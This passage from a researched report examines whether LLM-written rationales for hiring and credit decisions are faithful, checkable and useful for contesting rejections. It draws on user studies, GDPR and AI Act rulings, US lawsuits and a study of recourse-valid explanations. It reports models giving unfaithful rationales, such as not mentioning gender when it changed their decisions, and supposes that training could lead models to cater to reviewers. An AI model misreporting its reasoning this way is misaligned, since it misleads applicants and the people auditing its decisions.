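| Explanation by a human expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation by the LLM | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

With the LLM's explanations, participants did better than the AI alone, which scored 60%. They also gained 24 points over seeing only the AI's answer. By the accuracy formula above, about 16 of those points came from accepting more right answers and 8 from correcting more wrong ones. They still left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected. The evidence for better error correction is weaker than the evidence for the overall gain. Each group had only 20 people, and the paper reports the same test statistic for error correction as for overall accuracy, which may be a copying mistake.

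Explanations didn't make people more accurate at visual puzzles where they had to find the missing panel of a pattern. In a test with 27 people, accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer, then stayed about the same (48.8%) when they saw a written or heat-map explanation. Their confidence rose only after the explanation. A separate group that saw written explanations corrected 16.2% of the AI's wrong answers.

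*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) argues that people weigh the effort of checking an explanation against the effort of doing the task themselves, which could explain why results differ. If checking takes nearly as much work as the task, they have little reason to check. A logic question contains everything needed to test an argument about it. A written account of a visual pattern is harder to follow, and the medical students could test an explanation only if they already knew the medicine. The effort of checking can't fully account for the results, though, because the experts' explanations of the logic questions helped much less than the LLM's.

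In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested links to sources, which make an AI's answers easier to check. They gave 308 people hard yes-or-no questions along with the AI's answers. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as the AI.

| What participants saw | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67.2% | 78.2% |
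| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Even without explanations, people often followed wrong answers because Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Sources alone increased agreement with right answers and reduced agreement with wrong ones, but adding an explanation to the sources undid most of that reduction. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened any of the links.

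Some explanations contained a contradiction that readers could spot without a link to a source. One answer stated that more than two thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, then gave the populations as 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it didn't. Only three explanations had such contradictions, and the researchers hadn't planted them, so those questions may also have differed in other ways.

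For the hospital, a useful rationale would point to the line of the application that supports each claim. A reviewer could then check "no intensive-care experience" in seconds and reject the claim if it was false. Checking "limited leadership potential" would still require reading the whole application, and perhaps an interview. Links to the application would not reveal facts that the model had used but left out of the rationale.

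### Being answerable for a process or for a result

Part of the appeal of rationales is the idea that people decide more carefully when they have to justify themselves. Psychologists distinguish process accountability from outcome accountability. A recruiter with process accountability must justify how they chose, for example by showing that they read every application and applied the same criteria to each. A recruiter with outcome accountability answers only for how well the people they hire perform. Process accountability protects careful recruiters from blame for bad luck, but it can also protect a recruiter who followed every step and still chose badly.

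Early research mostly favoured process accountability, but later work found limits. De Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, ran three studies in which people made judgements from several pieces of information. Process accountability led to better judgements than outcome accountability in simple tasks, where each piece of information counts separately, but not in complex tasks, where the meaning of one piece depends on another. Adding points for experience and certificates is a simple task in this sense, while deciding that a nurse's short experience matters less because of recent specialist training is complex.

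*Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (2017) points out that laboratory results may not carry over to work where chance plays a large part. Hiring is work of this kind. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, call accountability "no panacea". Having to justify a decision can also make people cater to their audience. *Do the Right Thing*, a study of managers, calls one form of this "policy bolstering". A manager in an advertising agency's research department may favour numerical analysis because colleagues there expect it, while one in the creative department favours personal judgement, and their decisions may not improve.

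This mechanism doesn't transfer easily to a model. A recruiter who expects questions may look for weak points before deciding, because a poor answer could damage their reputation or career. An LLM in use has no career to protect, and the hospital's questions about C's rationale don't change the model unless someone uses them in training. Asking for reasons before a score can still change the score, but for a different reason: they become part of the text the model uses to produce it.

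Training is a closer equivalent of accountability. Rewarding a model for correct rankings resembles outcome accountability, and in some listwise rankers it made written reasoning more useful. If the model is instead rewarded for reasons that reviewers like, the training resembles process accountability to an audience that can't see the process, and the model could respond by catering to that audience, as the managers did. The training by Hase and Potts avoids some of this problem because it checks the reasons against what the model does when the case is changed.

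Accountability can directly affect how people use a model, but the effect depends on what they are held accountable for. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as lenders who used an AI's predictions of default. When they saw from the explanations that the AI penalised non-white or female borrowers, they were more likely to override its profit-maximising recommendation. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they sought out the predictions and avoided the explanations. A hospital that judged its reviewers only on how quickly they filled posts could give them a similar reason not to read the rationales.

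### What a record of reasons can be used for

Even a rationale that misstates how the model ranked a candidate puts a standard in writing, and a reviewer can compare it with the standards in other rationales. Suppose candidate B's rationale describes eight months of intensive care work as "solid experience", while candidate C's describes ten months as "limited". Those descriptions can't together justify ranking B ahead of C. A reviewer who read only C's rationale would miss the inconsistency, but one who read both could notice it, and the hospital could correct it without knowing how the model reached its decision.

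With enough rationales, the hospital can also look for patterns. Suppose 50 women and 50 men have an employment gap of a year or more, and the rationales list it as a weakness for 30 of the women and 12 of the men. The difference may come from other features of their applications, or the names may have affected the wording but not the decisions. Even so, the hospital now knows what to test next. It can also check the rationales for false statements about an application and for criteria it never approved.

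Consistent reasons are weaker evidence of fair treatment. Nearly every application has several weaknesses, and a rationale need not mention them all. If B has poor references and C has little intensive-care experience, the model could rank either one lower and give a true reason, based on a standard it also states for other candidates. The record would look fair even if C's name had decided the order. To test whether it had, the hospital would have to change the name and rerun the model, so it should keep the application, the prompt and the exact model version along with the rationale.

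## Whether a rejected candidate can use the rationale to contest the decision

A rationale can help a rejected candidate find a factual error, and European law gives some candidates a right to know how an automated system actually reached its decision. But correcting the error, or remedying a weakness that the rationale correctly identifies, may not reverse the rejection, especially in a ranking, where the outcome also depends on the other candidates.

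### What a challenge needs

C, the nurse who came third for two interview places, needs four things to contest the hospital's decision. C must know that a model ranked the applicants, which an ordinary rejection email doesn't reveal. C also needs the actual reasons for the ranking, because disputing a reason that played no part in it can't change the result. The hospital must have a way to correct errors before it fills the places, and someone with the power to change the ranking must consider the challenge.

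If the rationale gives "no intensive-care experience" as the reason and C's application lists six months of it, C can point out the error even if the rationale is unfaithful. C could instead argue that the job is in an outpatient clinic, where intensive-care experience shouldn't count. That argument helps only if the reason is faithful. Otherwise, the hospital could drop the criterion and get the same ranking. If C suspects that gender decided the matter, the rationale probably won't help, because models in hiring tests rarely or never mentioned gender when it had changed their decisions.

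A faithful rationale can support a legal claim even if the reason it gives looks harmless. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a US lawsuit over software that screens job applicants, one plaintiff alleged that the software penalised employment gaps linked to medical leave. A judge let this disability claim proceed in June 2026, according to *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026), an overview by the law firm Epstein Becker Green. An applicant whose rationale cited an employment gap could use it as a starting point for a similar claim, but would probably need data on many applicants to prove it. Another judge in the case ruled that the plaintiffs could obtain factual data about how the tools performed, although Workday might be able to withhold some bias tests that its lawyers had requested.

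### Finding out about the ranking

Some applicants never learn that there is a ranking to dispute. Eightfold AI, a Californian company, sells software that scores job applicants from 0 to 5 on their likelihood of success. Two applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued the company in January 2026. Their *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act*, written by the law firm Outten & Golden and the non-profit Towards Justice, alleges that Eightfold ranks applicants against one another and that employers typically review only those near the top. It also alleges that applicants may not know a report about them exists and have no meaningful chance to dispute it. Kistler, a product manager with almost 20 years of experience, applied for thousands of jobs in four years without getting an interview, according to CNews' *Нейросети вносят людей в «черные списки»* (2026),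 a Russian news report based on the Guardian's coverage.

The plaintiffs suing Eightfold rely on the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a 1970 law on companies that compile reports about people for lenders, insurers and employers, so they don't have to prove that the scores are biased. If the law covers Eightfold, the company must give applicants a way to review and correct their reports. The complaint quotes a Senate report on the original bill, which warned that people can't give their side of the story if they don't know that a report led to their rejection.

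Eightfold disputes the allegations. A spokesperson told Reuters that its systems use only information from candidates and employers and that it does not scrape social media (Jacobs, *Lawsuit targets AI hiring systems used by Microsoft and Salesforce*). In April 2026 the company asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the Act does not cover software that analyses information people provide for an employer's internal use (MLex, *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case*, 2026). The suit began in a state court but by then was before a federal court in northern California (Akin, *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use*, 2026).

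The plaintiffs can no longer rely on the regulator's guidance. In 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that administers the Act, advised that the Act could cover scores of this kind, but the Trump administration withdrew that advice in May 2025, according to FindLaw. In September 2026 Epstein Becker Green still described the suit as a test of whether applicant scores bring a vendor under consumer-reporting law.

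Even a win for the plaintiffs might not give applicants reasons they could use to contest a rejection. An applicant who saw their report could correct a wrong job title or a missing qualification. A score of 2.5 out of 5 is harder to dispute because it is a prediction, not a record of fact. A right to correct errors doesn't obviously include a right to know how the software weighed accurate information.

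Correcting one employer's records may not be enough either. According to CNews, Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor at Emory University, warned that a system used by several companies can repeat an earlier rejection, which has the effect of a blacklist. Since January 2026, employers in Illinois have had to tell applicants when they use AI in hiring decisions, so Ajunwa's statement that no US law requires such disclosure is out of date. From October 2027, Connecticut will require a notice that also covers the kinds of personal data the software analyses and how it assesses them. C would learn from such a notice that a model was involved, but not why it placed C third.

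### What European law requires an explanation to describe

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, covers more of what C needs. It applies to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person, and its preamble gives online recruitment without human involvement as an example. The organisation must disclose that it makes such decisions. In most cases, the person can demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the result. They can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

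The main ruling on what this phrase means is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman identified as CK a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy. When she asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data about her equal weight. It also gave her information suggesting that her credit standing was very good, which contradicted the assessment.

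The court held that people in CK's position can demand an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is sufficient. The court suggested that, for a profile like CK's, it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. Dun & Bradstreet also had to explain how it had reached its real assessment, because the one it had sent her was different.

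An unfaithful rationale would not meet this standard. If the hospital's model ranked C lower because of a gap in employment and the rationale cited a missing certificate, the rationale would not describe the procedure actually applied. It is less clear how much an explanation may omit. The court wrote that people must be able to understand which of their personal data the process used. An LLM reads the whole application, so an accurate list of the data used would include everything in it, and C would still not know which parts affected the ranking.

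The court's suggestion about different data is more useful to C. The hospital could follow it by changing C's data, running the model again and reporting the new score. Asking the model to predict that score would be less reliable, since the models that Mayne and colleagues tested often misjudged how large a change was needed to alter their decisions.

The ruling gives people a strong right to a faithful explanation but a weaker means of checking it. CK could see that something was wrong because the explanation contradicted the refusal. If C's rationale agrees with C's rejection, C has no such clue. An expert appointed by a Vienna court had proposed that Dun & Bradstreet disclose its formula, CK's value for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could verify the explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union did not require this list.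 If a company believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

This procedure could matter a lot for rankings because C's place depends on B's application as well as C's own. The hospital has good reason not to send B's application to C, but a regulator or judge could compare the two.

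Enforcing the right to an explanation can also take far longer than a hiring round, and a rejected candidate would need an answer within days or weeks. An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had not given CK a proper explanation. CK then had to go back to court to enforce that decision, and the European judgment came more than five years after the original ruling.

The hospital might argue that the GDPR's rules on automated decisions don't apply because a person approves the shortlist. In an earlier case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the same court held that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if the company that receives the score relies heavily on it. Reviewers in experiments often followed an AI's recommendations, so a person's approval might not exempt the hospital from the rules.

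Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions in which people have a larger role. It applies when an organisation decides "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk AI systems, including those that filter applications or evaluate job candidates. A rejected candidate can use it if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI's role and of the "main elements of the decision taken", according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

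The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 law that amended the AI Act, did not change the wording of Article 86. Other provisions of the Act determine when the Act's rules start to apply, so C would have to confirm that the right already applied when the decision was made.

Article 86 has no phrase as strict as "actually applied". A rationale that left out the main ground for the rejection would probably fail to comply, but one that omitted a small influence might pass. The organisation also has to explain its own decision, which may differ from explaining the model's score. If the hospital's reviewer simply invited the top two, the main element of the decision was the ranking. A rationale about C's lack of intensive-care experience would then misdescribe what the reviewer did, even if that factor had lowered the model's score. Article 86 gives C a right to an explanation, but not to a correction or a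 new decision.

### The American rule on reasons for refusing credit

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, already requires US lenders that refuse credit to give the applicant the principal reasons, either with the refusal or on request. The official interpretation of the rule requires these reasons to describe factors the lender actually considered.

An unsound rationale would break the lending rule if it gave a factor that the lender hadn't considered. It could comply and still mislead if the lender considered the factor but it made no difference. An incomplete rationale could comply if the missing factor was minor. The rule doesn't cover hiring, so a rejected candidate couldn't rely on it, but it is a possible model for a law on applicant rankings.

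A lender or employer could follow all these rules and still give a reason that doesn't help the person change the result. The European court came closest to addressing this when it suggested explaining how different data would have affected the result, but it did not make this a general requirement.

### A true reason that leaves the person denied

*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) studies this problem in decisions that follow fixed rules. In one example, a family applying for public housing in the United States has net assets above the $100,000 limit and also owns a home it could live in. Either fact bars the family under the rules. Given the rules and the application, Gemma-4-12B, an open model, explained that the family's assets were too high. This is true, and the model cited the correct regulation. But if the family brings its assets below the limit and reapplies, it will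 be refused again because it still owns the home.

Arunkumar V calls an explanation recourse-valid if some change to the facts it cites could reverse the decision. The facts that define the request have to stay the same, so for a student denied one grant, applying for a different one doesn't count as recourse.

To work out when an explanation is recourse-valid, Arunkumar V defines a reason as a smallest set of facts that guarantees a denial whatever the other facts are. The family's denial has two reasons, each containing one fact:

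reason 1 = {assets above the limit}

reason 2 = {owns a suitable home}

An explanation is recourse-valid exactly when it cites at least one changeable fact from every reason. The uncited facts are then not enough to force a denial, so some change to the cited facts will lead to approval. If the explanation misses a reason completely, that reason still guarantees a denial after the person has changed every cited fact. For the family, a recourse-valid explanation has to cite both the assets and the home.

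A single reason can be enough if it shares a fact with all the others. Suppose a hospital bars unregistered nurses from working night shifts and from working alone, and an unregistered nurse asks to work alone at night. The two reasons for refusing are {unregistered, night shift} and {unregistered, alone}. Both include being unregistered, so getting registered would remove both.

The study covers seven rule systems. Four control access to computer systems, and the other three set eligibility for food assistance, public housing and student aid in the United States. In six of the seven, no single reason gave recourse in 95% to 100% of the denials that had several reasons. The exception was a set of rules for access to computer code, in which all the reasons shared a fact about the user's role.

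### How often models' explanations gave recourse

Arunkumar V collected 141,750 explanations from 20 models. The standard prompt gave the model the rules, the request and the decision, and asked for two to four sentences for an audit log. Another model then listed the facts each explanation cited, and a program calculated whether changing them could reverse the decision. Arunkumar V also labelled 200 explanations by hand, and these labels matched the automated verdicts 95% of the time.

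The study first tested whether checking an explanation's truth would reveal that it gave no recourse. It scored each check by AUROC, the probability that the check rates a random explanation that gives recourse above a random one that doesn't. A perfect check scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. For denials with one reason, checking whether the explanation gave a reason that applied scored 0.93 among the smaller open models. For denials with several reasons, the same check scored 0.49 across all 20 models, no better than guessing.

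Explanations gave recourse 48% of the time when they fully covered no reason, 49% when they fully covered one, and 75% when they fully covered two or more. An explanation that covers no reason in full can still give recourse if it cites one fact from each reason.

LLM judges also missed the problem when asked whether the explanations were correct. Three judges rated 84% to 89% of them 4 or 5 out of 5, but the ratings were little better than chance at identifying the explanations that gave recourse (0.56 to 0.62). When asked whether acting on the explanation would work, GPT-6 Luna scored 0.97 and Gemma-4-31B 0.92, but Qwen3.8-27B scored only 0.67. A company could therefore use an LLM judge to screen its explanations, provided it asked whether acting on them would work and had tested the judge first.

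Stronger models gave recourse more often. The five frontier models did so in 92–99% of denials with several reasons, compared with 44–97% for open models of 27 to 32 billion parameters and 23–70% for smaller ones. Letting four of the open models reason before answering raised their rates from 40–77% to 89–99%. Denials with four or more independent reasons remained harder, and the frontier models averaged 84% on them.

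Asking a model to tell the person exactly what would need to change had almost no effect on the rate of recourse-valid explanations in the three models tested. Asking it to name every rule behind the denial raised the rate by 14 to 61 percentage points in the 14 open models that had scored below 90%, and by at most 5 points in the frontier models, which had little room to improve. The smaller models also cited more facts when asked for every rule, 4.6 on average instead of 3.3, and a larger share of those facts had nothing to do with the denial. An explanation that cited every fact in the application would always count as recourse-valid if recourse existed, but the applicant would not know what to change first.

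Recourse validity is also a generous standard, because an explanation meets it if some change to the cited facts would reverse the decision, even if the explanation never suggests that change. When Arunkumar V reran the decision with the exact changes that three smaller models had proposed, those changes reversed the denial in 17% to 21% of cases, although 25% to 34% of the same explanations were recourse-valid. The family, for example, might be approved after reducing its assets and selling its home, but it would be refused again if it followed advice to reduce its assets to $120,000 and sell the home.

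Sometimes no advice can help applicants because nothing they can change would reverse the decision. When the study treated facts such as citizenship as fixed, this was true of 45% to 86% of the benefit denials that had several reasons. The figures weight every possible combination of facts equally, so they don't show how common the problem is among real applicants. The study didn't test whether models tell people when no change would help.

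Models also did much worse when they weren't given the rules. Without them, Gemma-4-31B gave recourse in 58% of denials instead of 97%, and in the housing system its rate fell from 100% to 15%. If an employer asked a general chatbot to explain a score from a vendor's software, the chatbot would similarly have the application and the score but would have to guess what connected them.

### Recourse when candidates compete

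Arunkumar V did not test rankings, but the definition of a reason can be extended to them. Suppose the hospital tells C that the weakness was a lack of intensive-care experience, and that this is true and did lower the score. B, in second place, has 0.74. The hospital edits C's application in several ways and reruns the model, with these invented results:

| Change to C's application | C's score | Interview |
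|---|---|---|
| None | 0.61 | No |
| Add intensive-care experience | 0.70 | No |
| Add a specialist certificate | 0.67 | No |
| Add both | 0.76 | Yes |

C lacks both the certificate and intensive-care experience. If these are the only things C can change, lacking either one guarantees a rejection, so C's case has the same structure as the family's. A rationale that names only one of the gaps is true but gives C no recourse, because C would still be rejected after closing that gap alone.

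The same problem arises when a candidate challenges a factual error. If C had the experience and the model overlooked it, the hospital should correct C's score to 0.70, but C would still rank third. The hospital could reply fairly by admitting the error and explaining why it didn't change the result.

Unlike the limit on a family's assets, the cutoff in a ranking depends on who else applies. C could spend two years gaining both qualifications, apply again with a score of 0.76, and still miss out because the second-best applicant has 0.80, even though nothing in the original rationale was false. The number of places also limits how many people can benefit from good advice. If the hospital gave twenty rejected nurses advice that would have got each an interview, and they all followed it, at most two could get one. Eligibility rules have no such limit, because one family's assets don't affect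 whether another family qualifies.

C therefore needs the scores from this round to contest the decision. The cutoffs from several earlier rounds would be more useful for deciding whether two years of training are worthwhile before applying again. If the second-best score had ranged from 0.68 to 0.85 across those rounds, the hospital could tell C that 0.76 would have been enough in some of them but not in others.

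If the model wrongly credited B with a certificate, C might also deserve an interview without any change to C's own application. Someone therefore has to check the applications just above the cutoff as well as the complainant's.

Listwise ranking may not produce scores to compare. The hospital would have to rank the whole group again with the edited application included, preferably several times with the applications in different orders. The useful result would be how often C reached the top two with each change.

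### What a useful rationale would add

For C, the most useful additions would be the cutoff, the comparison that decided the case and the measured effect of each change. The hospital could write:

"We invited two applicants to interview. The lower of their scores was 0.74, and yours was 0.61. The invited applicant nearest to you had intensive-care experience and a specialist certificate, and we found neither in your application. With both, your score would have been about 0.76, but either one alone would not have been enough. If you have either qualification, please tell us by Friday. A nurse manager will then recheck your application and the invited applicants' before we hold any interviews."

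This message gives C more to act on than "no intensive-care experience" does: a fact to check, the size of the gap, a deadline and a person who can change the result. It also shows that one qualification alone would not have been enough, which could keep C from pursuing it on that assumption.

The hospital should get the numbers by rerunning the ranker, and could then ask a model to put them into words. This follows Arunkumar V's recommendation to build explanations from the decision procedure. When three smaller models received a complete list of the reasons for a denial, their explanations gave recourse in an average of 95% of cases. A ranker has no such list, so the hospital would have to choose which changes to the application to test. It should also add an irrelevant sentence as a control and repeat each run. If C's score varies between 0.55 and 0.75 on an unchanged application, the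 gap of 0.13 is not a sound basis for telling C what to improve.

More detail can also reveal information about other applicants. With two places, the cutoff is B's score, so C learns something about B's application if C knows who B is. The hospital could give a rounded score or describe the invited applicants' qualifications as a group, though a group of two offers little privacy. Applicants who know what raises a score can also tailor their applications to it or make false claims. The hospital can check a certificate with the body that issued it, but an applicant can easily add a phrase such as "strong leadership", which is hard to verify.
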